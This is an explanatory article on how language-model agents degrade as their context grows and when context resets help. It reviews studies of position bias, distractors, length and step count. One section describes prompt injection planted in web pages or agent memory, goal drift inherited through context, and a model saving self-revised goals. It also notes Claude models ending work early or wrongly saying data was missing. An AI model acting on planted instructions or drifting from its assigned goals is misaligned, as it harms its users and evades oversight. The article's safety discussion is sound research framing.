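# Long-context degradation in language-model agents, and when a fresh context improves performance

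## Agents, context windows and the claim that resets cost capability

Long-context degradation is the fall in a language model's performance as the text in its context window grows. It matters most for agents, programs in which a model works through a task over dozens or hundreds of steps, because every step adds text. One remedy is to clear that text and have the agent start again from the task description, with or without notes on its work so far. Developers and researchers have tried this on web searches, coding tasks and software projects that run for hours, and the agent's success rate sometimes rises and sometimes falls. Some AI safety researchers want agents to forget regularly for reasons unrelated to performance, and they need to know how much this would reduce performance.

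### How an agent's context grows

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The context is all the text a model receives when it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum number of tokens allowed for input and output combined. A model carries nothing over from one output to the next on its own, so anything it needs to know about the task beyond its training has to be in the context. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for developers using its Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory" that holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, messages, images, the results of tool calls and the text the model generates, including its reasoning. Recent Claude models accept 1 million tokens, and older ones accept 200,000.

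An agent runs in a loop instead of stopping after one reply, as a chatbot does. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. A program sends the model its instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a directory. If the reply is a tool request, the program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer. The program that runs the loop and decides what goes into the context is called the harness. The full record of reasoning, tool calls and results on one task is called the trajectory.

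If an agent makes 50 tool calls and each returns 2,000 tokens, the results take up 100,000 tokens, half of a 200,000-token window. The model reads far more than that in total, because it rereads the earlier results every time it decides what to do next. It reads no results before its first call, 2,000 tokens before its second, 4,000 before its third, and all 100,000 before its final answer, for a total of 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens. In general, *n* calls that return *r* tokens each require *r* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens of reading, so doubling the calls roughly quadruples the reading. Clearing the context after the 25th result would cut the total to about 1.3 million tokens, including one extra pass in which the model reads everything so far and writes a short note for the fresh context. This assumes the agent repeats none of the earlier work.

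Results of 2,000 tokens are also fairly small. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic tutorial, sets up a research agent that reads eight review articles of about 41,000 tokens each. The fifth article would overflow a 200,000-token window.

Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which stores the computation for the part of a prompt that has not changed since the last request. Bolin reports that with caching, the cost of running the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation instead of quadratically. The cache works only where the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so a harness that rewrites or deletes old material loses the saving on everything after the edit. Cached tokens also still count toward the window. The larger problem is that performance can decline well before the window is full. Anthropic warns in its documentation that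 accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect called context rot, and applies this warning to models with million-token windows too.

### What a harness can do with old text

The simplest harness keeps everything until the task ends or the window is full. The alternatives differ in how much they remove and what they put in its place. *When History Is Multimodal* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2026) defines these options formally for a comparison of search and data-analysis agents. *H* is the history up to a given step, *B* is the token budget, and *M*(*H*; *B*) is what the harness leaves of that history. Full retention is *M*(*H*; *B*) = *H*. Discard-all, which drops the history without summarizing it, is *M*(*H*; *B*) = ∅. Under the paper's definitions, the result of any method between these extremes must be non-empty and cost less to read than *H*.

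Trimming is the mildest intervention. In Anthropic's version, which He describes, the harness replaces old tool results with short placeholders but keeps the record of each call. By default, it starts once the context reaches 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent results. Trimming loses little as long as the agent can fetch the material again, for example by rereading a file.

Compaction goes further and replaces the older conversation, including the user's messages and the model's reasoning, with a summary, and the same run continues from there. Anthropic's default threshold for triggering it is 150,000 tokens. Codex does something similar, but its summary includes an encrypted item that, according to Bolin, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. He points out that any summary may leave out a detail that seems dispensable at the time but matters twenty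 steps later. For this reason, many harnesses also let the agent keep notes in files, which it can consult after a compaction or in a later session.

A context reset clears the window entirely and starts a fresh agent from the task prompt plus whatever the harness passes on, usually a handoff note recording progress and next steps. An engineering post from Anthropic contrasts this with compaction, which preserves continuity but doesn't give the agent a clean slate. That mattered with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed what Anthropic calls context anxiety, wrapping up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. The post also notes that resets complicate the harness, add tokens and delay, and depend on a note good enough for the next agent to pick up the work. It describes dropping resets altogether with a later model.

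A harness can also reset the context without any note. This is called "discard-all", but papers differ on how much recent material survives. In Su and colleagues' equation none does, but in their experiments the agent keeps its most recent turn or turns. An agent that can still see its last search result is in a better position than one that has only the original question, so two results labelled "discard-all" may come from different interventions.

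### What survives a reset

An agent with an empty context can still recover information from notes, files and anything else it has changed. Resets therefore have three levels, depending on how much of this information they also remove.

A context-only reset clears the context but keeps the agent's notes and files. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) used one to keep coding agents running by themselves for tens of hours. The experimenters restarted the session every hour and, five minutes before each restart, told the agent to update its memory files. Compaction had not been enough, because after a few hours the agent became less active and often fell into idle loops. The paper reports that the hourly reset helped, but presents it as a practical remedy, without a measured comparison.

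A context-and-notes reset deletes the agent's notes along with its context but leaves its changes to the environment in place. A fresh coding agent would then find a half-finished function in the repository with no explanation of how it got there. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) credits Zheng (2025) with the security observation that resetting a model's message history does not undo anything the agent has already written to its environment. If a malicious web page led the agent to alter a configuration file, the altered file remains after the reset.

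A full restart resets the environment as well as the context, which erases all earlier mistakes and all useful work.

Su and colleagues offer a good criterion for telling these apart, which is whether the agent can still read the old history at any later step. Looking only at the context just after the reset is not enough, because a context that contains only a file path looks almost as empty as one after discard-all. If the path leads to a complete log, the agent can still look up everything that was removed.

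A reset within a task interrupts work in progress, and the agent has to reconstruct that progress in the fresh context. Forgetting between tasks leaves each task intact but removes what the agent learned from earlier ones, such as a company's filing conventions or the errors that a certain form tends to produce. A harness can do one without the other. For a long time, most chatbots kept every word within a conversation but forgot everything between conversations. A benchmark that clears the context in the middle of a question measures only the harm from interruption, so a good result is not evidence that an agent can do without what it learns from earlier tasks.

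### The case for resets and the usual objection

The safety argument starts from the observation that anything that enters an agent's context or memory can keep influencing it, including the agent's own errors and instructions planted by an attacker. An attacker can hide these instructions in a web page or an email so that an agent will read them as commands. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tests this sort of attack on agents with long-term memory. It finds that neither truncating nor summarizing the memory reliably removes a malicious instruction, and that an agent under the attacker's influence can still appear useful on normal tasks. Goal drift can also pass from one agent to another through context. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models managing a simulated hedge fund mostly stuck to their assigned goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when their context contained the record of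 a weaker agent that had already strayed.

Alex Mallen turned this concern into a proposal in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He worries that a model which behaves well at release might occasionally write a harmful idea into a long-term memory shared by many copies of it, and that the idea might then spread. He calls the threat speculative and knows of no clear concrete example. One of his countermeasures is to make the system "more stateless", for example by periodically deleting its long-term memory or limiting its context. He also lists countermeasures that might remove much of the risk with little loss of capability: enlisting the model's own help, auditing it repeatedly, and monitoring it with a separate copy that has no memory. He doesn't estimate how much capability would be lost by making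 the working agent stateless, but its absence from that list suggests that he doesn't expect the loss to be small.

A later forum post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes another risk, which can arise without an attacker or an error. A model may reflect on its own goals while working and revise them. Until recently, its conclusions disappeared when the chat ended, but an agent with persistent memory can save them and act on them later. The post argues that the danger is much smaller when memories are bounded and stored as readable text, because developers can then inspect or remove them.

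One argument against having agents forget regularly is that memory is a large part of what makes a worker useful. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an agent without lasting memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge but can form no new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions but would not be very employable, since even data entry benefits from learning which errors are common. Longer tasks also need memory to keep track of subtasks. An agent that forgets must work out each solution again, and it may fail the next time. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* similarly argues that models will probably have to keep acquiring knowledge over time to be truly useful economically. Epoch AI estimates that a million tokens of screenshots covers at most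 half an hour of computer work, far too little for an agent to pick up much tacit knowledge.

Herd's argument does not show that agents should keep everything, and he does not claim that it does. He also warns in the same essay that memory, which makes agents valuable, lets their goals change, and memory is what worries Mallen. Herd's analogy is mainly about learning from one task to the next, and it is not a measurement. It also has no counterpart to context rot, since remembering the morning's work does not usually make a person worse at the afternoon's. It is therefore an empirical question whether regular resets within a single task make an agent's success rate much lower than if it had carried on.

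### Four things that grow together

That question is hard to answer from ordinary experience because several things change at once as an agent works. By the 50th tool call in the example above, the context is long. A fact from the 25th call now sits in the middle, where models tend to use information less well than at the start or the end, a pattern called "lost in the middle". The context has also collected bad content, including the agent's own mistakes, distractors (text that resembles what the task needs but is wrong or irrelevant) and stale state, such as the old version of a file that the agent has since edited. Finally, the agent has taken 50 steps and could have gone wrong at any of them. A higher failure rate on long tasks therefore doesn't show which of these factors is responsible.

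Each cause calls for a different remedy. If length alone degrades performance, any method that shortens the context should help, and trimming may work as well as a reset. If the problem is the position of a key fact, the harness could repeat that fact at the end of the prompt. A reset can help most when the problem is bad content, provided that the handoff note does not copy that content. A compaction summary can copy it too.

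Agents can also fail more often on longer tasks simply because there are more steps to get right. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) starts from a simple model in which each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, so a task of *H* dependent steps succeeds with probability *r*<sup>*H*</sup>. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right would complete a 50-step task about 36% of the time, even with a clean context. In this model, a reset helps only if it raises *r*, and it may do harm because a fresh agent often has to take extra steps to work out the state of the task. To separate the causes of failure, Mittal gives models the same sequence of operations under three conditions: one instruction per turn with the full history, the same turns with a shortened history, and all the operations in a single prompt. The shortened history does not isolate the effect of length, because shortening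 also removes reasoning that the agent might have needed.

### What a fair test holds equal

For a fair comparison between resetting and continuing, both agents need the same total token budget, counted across all contexts and including the tokens spent on handoff notes. Otherwise the resetting agent can do better just by working longer. An agent that keeps everything must stop when its window is full, while one that resets can continue for as many windows as the harness allows. On a search question, each new window is also another attempt.

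The two agents also need the same environment. If one continues with the files it has edited and the other starts from a clean copy, the experiment compares continuing with a full restart, and the result is only weak evidence about resetting the context alone. A handoff note written by a human or a stronger model gives the fresh agent help that the continuing agent never had. A harness that resets only after the benchmark's hidden tests have failed also gives the fresh agent extra help, because an agent in real use has no such signal.

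Su and colleagues meet most of these conditions. They use the same model, harness, tools, prompt and stopping rule throughout, and every strategy that removes history does so 64,000 tokens into a 128,000-token window. They run each question three times. They count the uncached tokens each strategy uses but do not equalize the totals, so readers have to weigh accuracy against token use when interpreting the results. Discard-all does better than full retention on the text searches taken together.

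Even careful benchmarks that reset only long contexts may understate how much resetting on a fixed schedule would hurt performance. A reset at 64,000 tokens comes after the context has had time to deteriorate, when clearing it is most likely to help. A reset for safety would have to come on a schedule, whether or not the agent was struggling, and might interrupt a half-finished edit.

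## Single-prompt experiments on length, position and distracting text

An agent's context changes in several ways at once, but a single-prompt experiment can vary one thing at a time, such as the length of the text, the position of the sentence that holds the answer, or the number of misleading sentences. The model receives one long text and one question and gives one answer, so the number of steps cannot explain a lower score.

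### The dip in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions came from real Google searches. The other passages were distractors, which a search system picked as the most relevant to the question among passages without the answer. The researchers moved the answer passage to different places in the list and counted a reply as correct if it included an accepted answer.

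GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% when it received only the answer passage. When distracting passages were added, accuracy was highest with the answer at the beginning or end and lowest with it in between. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20% depending on the answer's position. With 20 or 30 passages, its worst scores were below the 56.1% it achieved with none.

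These contexts were very short by current standards, with 20 passages of at most 100 tokens each fitting in the model's window of about 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5-Turbo with a version whose window was four times as large, and the two scored almost identically at every position when the prompt fit in both windows.

The same paper also tests whether models can copy something out of a long context. The prompt was a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the partner of a given one. Anthropic's Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly at every length, while GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. Putting the request both before and after the list made performance nearly perfect, but doing the same with the Wikipedia questions barely changed the results. Repeating the task description at the end of a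 long context may therefore help an agent look something up, but not help it much in choosing between similar passages.

### How attention depends on position

Most current language models are transformers, networks of stacked layers in which each token gathers information from the tokens before it. The mechanism is called attention. For token *i* and each token *j* up to and including *i*, the layer computes a score *s*<sub>*ij*</sub> for how relevant *j* is to *i*. It then converts the scores into weights:

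*a*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>*ij*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*k*≤*i*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*ik*</sub>)

Attention weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one token leaves less for the others. Suppose the token that holds a needed fact scores 5 points higher than all the others, which score the same. In a context of 1,000 tokens, it gets exp(5) / (exp(5) + 999), or about 13% of the weight. In a context of 100,000 tokens, it gets about 0.15%. To keep its 13%, it would need a score about 4.6 points higher. This dilution makes long contexts harder to use, but it doesn't set a fixed limit, because a model can learn to produce larger gaps between scores and each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel.

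Dilution may explain why length matters, but it doesn't explain a dip in the middle, since the formula treats all positions alike. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in the attention weights. They repeated the Wikipedia test with 20 passages on Vicuna, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and studied the questions it got wrong when the answer passage was tenth. They averaged the attention on each passage over its tokens and all the model's layers. Passages near the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle, even after the experimenters shuffled them, so the content of the passages was not the reason. Attention also seemed to matter for the answers, since in 526 of 712 examples (74%) the passage most similar to the model's answer was in the half of the passages that received more attention.

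Vicuna still gave the tenth position noticeably more attention when it held the answer than when it held another passage. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treated the attention on a passage as the sum of its relevance, a bias that depends only on its position, and noise. They estimated the bias by measuring the attention a dummy passage received in each position, then subtracted it. With the answer in the middle of 20 passages, the right passage ranked among the top three about 21% of the time by raw attention and 68% of the time by corrected attention. Applying the correction while the model was answering raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points on these questions.

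Where the bias comes from is the subject of Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They trace it to three parts of the architecture:

- Causal masking lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can see the first one, so its influence builds up from layer to layer.
- Residual connections add each layer's result to what a token already holds instead of replacing it. This keeps information where it is and favours recent tokens.
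- Positional encodings, the signals that tell a model where each token stands, often give extra weight to nearby tokens and so also favour recent ones.

The theory combines these by representing each layer as a matrix *R* = (1 − *λ*)*I* + *λA*. *A* holds the attention weights, *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged, and *λ* is the share of the result that comes from attention. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives each input token's influence on the last position, from which the model predicts the next token.

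Three tokens and two layers are enough to produce a U-shaped pattern of influence. In this example, each token attends equally to itself and to all earlier tokens, so the tokens differ only in their order. If attention supplies everything (*λ* = 1), the influence of the three tokens on the last position is 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, so the earliest has the most influence. If attention and the residual connection each supply half (*λ* = ½), the figures are 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token has the least.

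Herasimchyk and colleagues compared predicted and measured influence across 30 combinations of model and text collection. The average distance between the two was 0.09, against 0.62 for an earlier theory that left out residual connections. Their theory omits other parts of a transformer, including its feed-forward layers, and they don't claim that every transformer must show a U-shaped pattern. The theory also predicts only how much a token influences the output, not whether the answer is correct.

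Measurements show that early and late tokens get more attention and influence in the models studied. This may be why models answer worse when the fact is in the middle. Hsieh and colleagues call that explanation a conjecture, though their correction is good evidence for it. The bias doesn't always lead to errors. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which covers 18 models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, reports no notable difference between 11 positions on a task of finding one sentence in a long text. Kelly Hong, one of Chroma's researchers, said the same of the U-shaped curve in a talk summarized in hamel.dev's *P6* (2025). Position still mattered when Chroma had models copy a long run of repeated words containing one odd word. They placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning. A developer who knows only that a fact is in the middle of the context can't tell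 from this evidence whether a recent model will miss it.

### Questions that share no wording with the answer

In the usual test of long contexts, a model answers a question about one sentence (the "needle") hidden in a long document (the "haystack"). Recent models do very well at this, but the question often repeats the needle's words, so the model can succeed by matching them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes most of that help. In one example, the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The two share no keywords, so the model has to connect them through the fact that Kiasma is in Helsinki.

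*NoLiMa* reports that models did well in contexts below 1,000 tokens and much worse at 32,000, where 11 of them scored less than half as high as on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Models that reason at length before answering also struggled. The paper's explanation is that without matching words, attention has a harder time picking out the right sentence as the context grows. That fits the dilution calculation above, since a shared word is an easy way for a token to get a high attention score.

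Chroma's researchers object that 72.4% of the benchmark's question pairs require outside knowledge, so it tests more than matching by meaning. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why scores fall as the text gets longer. GPT-4o evidently had the knowledge, because it answered nearly every question correctly when the text was short.

Chroma ran its own version of the needle test, varying how closely the needle resembled the question. Its researchers wrote eight needles for each question, from near paraphrases to much vaguer statements, and measured the similarity with five models. The stronger models tested could handle even the vague needles on short inputs, but performance on vague needles fell faster as the input grew. Agents often have to find information that only loosely resembles the task description. For example, the description may ask for a working login page when the relevant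 line, 60,000 tokens back, is an error message about an expired certificate.

### Distracting text

Longer prompts usually contain more text that could mislead, so Chroma tested distractors separately. The question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the needle said it was to write every week. The distractors were similar statements that didn't answer the question, such as the best advice from a college professor, the worst advice from the classmate, or advice the narrator had once thought best "but not anymore". One distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered it far more than others, and the effect grew with the length of the input.

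When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while OpenAI's GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The benchmark counts both as failures, but the difference matters a lot for agents. An agent can search again after finding no answer, whereas it will act on a wrong answer it is confident in.

Chroma's most useful comparison for the question of resets uses LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a long chat history. For 306 questions, Chroma gave each model either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the parts needed for the answer, about 300 tokens. Every model did significantly better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering raised both scores, but the short version still scored higher. In one case with the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to calculate the number of days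 between two events, stating incorrectly that the chat did not give the dates.

Models also found the needle more easily when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when it left the essays intact. Chroma has no explanation for this. An agent's trajectory is connected text, more like the intact essays, so tests that pad the context with random sentences might understate how much long contexts hurt agents.

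Chroma develops retrieval technology, which selects relevant text so that a model need not read everything, and it therefore benefits from the conclusion that models do worse with long prompts. However, it has released its code, and *NoLiMa* supports the same conclusion. Chroma's experiments don't settle whether length itself hurts performance, because they lengthen the input by adding real text that competes with the needle.

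### Length when the model has found what it needs

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove that competition. They inserted filler between the evidence and the question in short arithmetic, general knowledge and programming problems, and in a simple task of adding three numbers from a list of 50. To check whether a model could still find the evidence, they asked it in a separate run to recite the problem word for word and accepted only an exact match.

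Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems exactly at 30,000 tokens, with ordinary essays as filler. That was about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2%. The researchers then replaced the essays with blank space. At 30,000 tokens, accuracy still fell by at least 7% on every task for both Llama and the other small model, Mistral-7B, and Llama's fell by 48% on the addition problems. Moving the evidence to the end, right before the question, did not prevent the loss.

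In the strictest version, Du and colleagues masked the filler, which gives it an attention weight of zero and so rules out dilution as the cause of any loss. The model uses the same evidence and question as in the short prompt, and only the distance between them differs. Llama's accuracy on the additions still fell from 97% to 47% at 30,000 masked tokens. On school arithmetic it fell from 86.1% to 66.5%. They connect the loss with an explanation from earlier work, that models see some positions more often than others in training. On that view, a model does poorly on a problem when its parts are further apart than they usually were in training.

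If that is right, better training should remove much of the harm, and results from the larger commercial models support this. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o made no mistakes on the additions and lost 7.0 points on arithmetic, 3.1 on programming and 1.0 on general knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.0 also made no mistakes on the additions and gained 6.2 points on arithmetic. The Claude results are unreliable because the table gives identical figures for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error. The paper's claim that length alone does harm therefore rests mostly on two small models. The effect on stronger models was modest and uneven, at least at this length.

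Du and colleagues tested a remedy that resembles a context reset, which they compare to starting a new chat. The model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, Mistral's arithmetic score rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it reached with no filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a separate benchmark of questions about documents. Like a handoff note, the method depends on the recited text being accurate. The researchers did not report the small models' results on the document benchmark because those models failed to find the evidence, which directly lowered their scores.

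*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) offers a way to check this division between finding and using evidence in longer texts. It extends *NoLiMa*'s texts to 1 million characters and requires models to cite the sentences they base their answers on. A wrong answer with the right citation would suggest that the model found the evidence but failed to use it, while a wrong citation would suggest that it failed to find the evidence.

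### Long documents at 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

All of these experiments hide a small amount of relevant text in a large amount of filler. A test in which much of the text matters is closer to what an agent reads. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) uses sets of business-style documents generated from a database of invented facts, so every correct answer is known and no model could have seen the documents in training. Some questions need one document, and others need facts from several, for example to calculate a count or a sum. A third group asks about people or details that don't appear in the documents, to test whether the model makes something up.

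Roig tested 35 open-weight models, 26 of them at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Of those 26, 25 scored lower at 128,000 tokens, by 3.2 to 28.3 percentage points. The median change was a loss of 10.4 points. The exception, a model with 1 billion parameters, rose from 25% to 29%, which he attributes to noise. Eleven models could also take 200,000 tokens. The scores below are the percentage of all questions answered correctly.

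| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 90.2 | 79.9 | 69.9 |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4 | 83.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 38.4 | not tested |

The models that scored best at 32,000 tokens tended to lose less by 128,000, but a small loss at one length didn't guarantee a small loss at the next. GLM 4.7 lost the least between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then dropped 26 points by 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.6 invented answers to 72% of the questions about things that weren't in the documents, up from 7% at 32,000. Tests at 128,000 tokens could therefore be a very poor guide to performance at 200,000 when setting a harness's threshold for clearing the context.

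Scores fell most on questions that needed several documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B, a programming model, fell from 93% to 61% on these questions, but it still scored 82% on single-document questions at 200,000 tokens. The main reason to be careful with Roig's figures as a measure of context rot is that a longer input has more documents, and adding up figures from more documents is harder even for a reader with perfect attention. He also reports each model's score at whichever temperature (the setting that controls how random its output is) worked best at that length, so his figures are best cases in that respect.

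### How much of the effect remains in newer models

None of the studies above tested the strongest models of late 2026, so how much of the effect remains in those models is partly guesswork. The older results suggest that it depends heavily on the task. Du and colleagues tested GPT-4o on questions about documents and found that its score fell by about 2 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens on one set of questions, and by 8 points on another. On *NoLiMa*, the same model lost 30 points by 32,000 tokens.

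Small open models are still weak at tasks where the question and the relevant text don't share wording. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on *NoLiMa* fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. The score of Qwen3-4B, a newer but smaller model, fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The paper's method, which changes how the model handles positions, raised the score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but only to 8.3% for Qwen3-4B. On a more conventional set of document questions, both models' scores fell about 15 points between 4,000 and 64,000 tokens.

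A reasonable guess is that the strongest models are now nearly reliable at plain lookup over about 100,000 tokens, but still do noticeably worse when they must infer which text is relevant or combine facts from many places. Anthropic's warning about its million-token models fits this guess. The length at which performance starts to drop has probably risen with each generation, so a result such as GPT-4o's at 32,000 tokens is a poor guide to when a current agent should clear its context.

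### From a single prompt to an agent's history

An agent can recover from some failures that are final in a single-prompt test. If it overlooks a line in a file, it can open the file again, and the new copy appears at the end of the context, where models tend to use information best. In other ways the tests are too easy. Researchers write the distractors, whereas an agent's context fills with its own earlier conclusions, which it has reason to trust even when they are wrong. For example, no needle test includes a plan that the model wrote 40 steps earlier and that no longer works.

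The comparison between 113,000 tokens and 300 also overstates the benefit of a short context, because whoever cut the chat history down to 300 tokens already knew the question and kept exactly what the answer needed. An agent writing a handoff note has to guess what a later step will need. Removing filler does no harm, but much of an agent's history is there because the agent looked for it. In *Continuous Context Management* (Hoy, Celik and colleagues, 2026), agents on 89 command-line tasks replaced their history after every step with a short memory they wrote themselves. Success fell for three of four models, for example from 58.4% to 40.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of these tasks were short, and with the full history the median task never filled more than about 18,000 tokens for any of the models, so there was probably little context rot to fix.

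## Experiments that separate the length of the context from the number of steps

As an agent works, its context grows, and so does the number of dependent steps it has to get right. Single-prompt experiments leave out the growth in steps. Clearing the context can undo the effect of length, but the agent still has to get the remaining steps right.

Agent transcripts can't show whether context length or the number of steps matters more, because length is partly a result of failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the number of operations a task requires from the number an agent performs, and notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. A struggling agent fills its context faster, so long contexts would be associated with low success rates even if length did no harm. An experiment has to deliberately change either the length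 or the number of steps.

### The same operations with less history

Mittal attempted this in September 2026 with nine models and 10,664 trajectories. Six of the models were open, with between 1.2 billion and 671 billion parameters, and three were commercial: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The tasks are synthetic, so a program can check every answer exactly, and they come in four families:

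- In Ledger, the model updates several account balances through a series of operations and then reports one of them.
- In Refchain, it follows one variable through a series of assignments mixed with distractors and reports the final value.
- In Cipher, it applies a sequence of edits to a short string.
- In ToolQA, an agent follows a hidden chain of nodes to a target. It learns where the next node is only by calling a tool on the current one, so it can't plan the route in advance.

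Mittal ran Ledger, Refchain and Cipher with 2 to 32 operations in each of the three conditions introduced earlier: the full history, a shortened history and a single prompt. The shortened history contained a recent window of turns and a record of the current state.

Success fell with the number of operations in all three conditions, but it was highest with the full history at every number of operations. Mittal measured the decline as the change in the logarithm of the odds of success each time the number of operations doubled. This slope was -0.44 with the full history and -0.69, which halves the odds at every doubling, with the shortened one. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 3 × 10<sup>-6</sup>). If a model succeeded 90% of the time at 2 operations, these slopes would lower its success rate at 32 operations to about 61% with the full history and 36% with the shortened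 one. The single prompt gave a slope of -0.40, statistically indistinguishable from that of the full history, but success started from a lower level.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline, and warns developers that cutting off old context to save money is likely to make their agents less reliable.

Success rates fell most steeply on ToolQA. Seven of the nine models reached the target every time when it was 2 steps away, but none did so in more than a third of runs when it was 16 steps away. The success rate of DeepSeek-V3, the largest open model, fell from 100% at 4 steps to 67% at 8 and 27% at 16.

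### Problems with the comparison

The shortened history also removed earlier turns that the model may have needed to keep track of its progress. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026), agents given no earlier screenshots often repeated the same action in a loop because they couldn't check whether the previous one had worked. Adding one earlier screenshot raised success substantially for every model. Four helped the agents follow more complicated changes, but beyond some point more history stopped helping. An agent therefore seems to need some recent history, but not necessarily the full history.

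The contexts were probably also too short for context rot. Thirty-two brief instructions with brief replies should come to a few thousand tokens, whereas the clearest losses in single-prompt experiments appeared at 32,000 tokens or more. Shortening such a history can remove useful information while doing little to reduce context rot. Similarly, Hoy and colleagues found that replacing the history lowered success on short command-line tasks. Mittal's result is good evidence that steps can cause failure in a short context, but it provides little evidence about whether length causes failure at 100,000 tokens.

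The comparison also leaves out ToolQA, the only family in which an agent chooses its own actions. ToolQA's scores are noisy. They are all consistent with 15 runs for each model and length, and the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rises from 7% at 4 steps to 33% at 16. All nine models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of current agents.

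Mittal also reports that agents get worse as a run goes on. Across the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, meaning that each step is riskier than the one before, but accuracy can also fall when the hazard is constant. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) defines the hazard as the probability of an error at a given step when there has been no earlier error of the same kind. Suppose each step has a constant 2% chance of spoiling the agent's record of the current state, and the agent never repairs it. The record would be correct 82% of the time at step 10 and only 55% at step 30, with no change in the hazard. Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from an error, so accumulated errors probably explain at least part of the fall from 0.58 to 0.44.

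Mittal's projection to real workloads is wrong as described. The paper raises the average reliability per step, 0.61, to the number of steps in a task, and gives success rates of 42% for tasks of 8 steps and 24% for tasks of 100. But 0.61<sup>8</sup> is about 0.02, and 0.61<sup>100</sup> is practically zero. Reaching 42% at 8 steps would need a reliability of about 0.90 per step, and 24% at 100 steps would need about 0.986, so no single value gives both. Projecting each model and task separately and then averaging could produce figures like these, because a few nearly perfect combinations would keep the average up however long the task. But the paper describes a projection from the mean, and the 42% should not serve as an estimate of how often real agents succeed.

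### Other evidence that steps matter in short contexts

Other work also finds that models fail more often as dependent steps accumulate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on puzzles that require an exact sequence of moves to turn one arrangement into another. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. Across models, accuracy fell to half between 19 and 31 moves, and truncating the context window made little difference to where this happened. The models worked through these moves in text. When they could run code instead, they solved 76–94% of the puzzles, compared with 17–42% without it. The limit therefore applies to steps a model carries out itself, and an agent with tools can avoid some of them.

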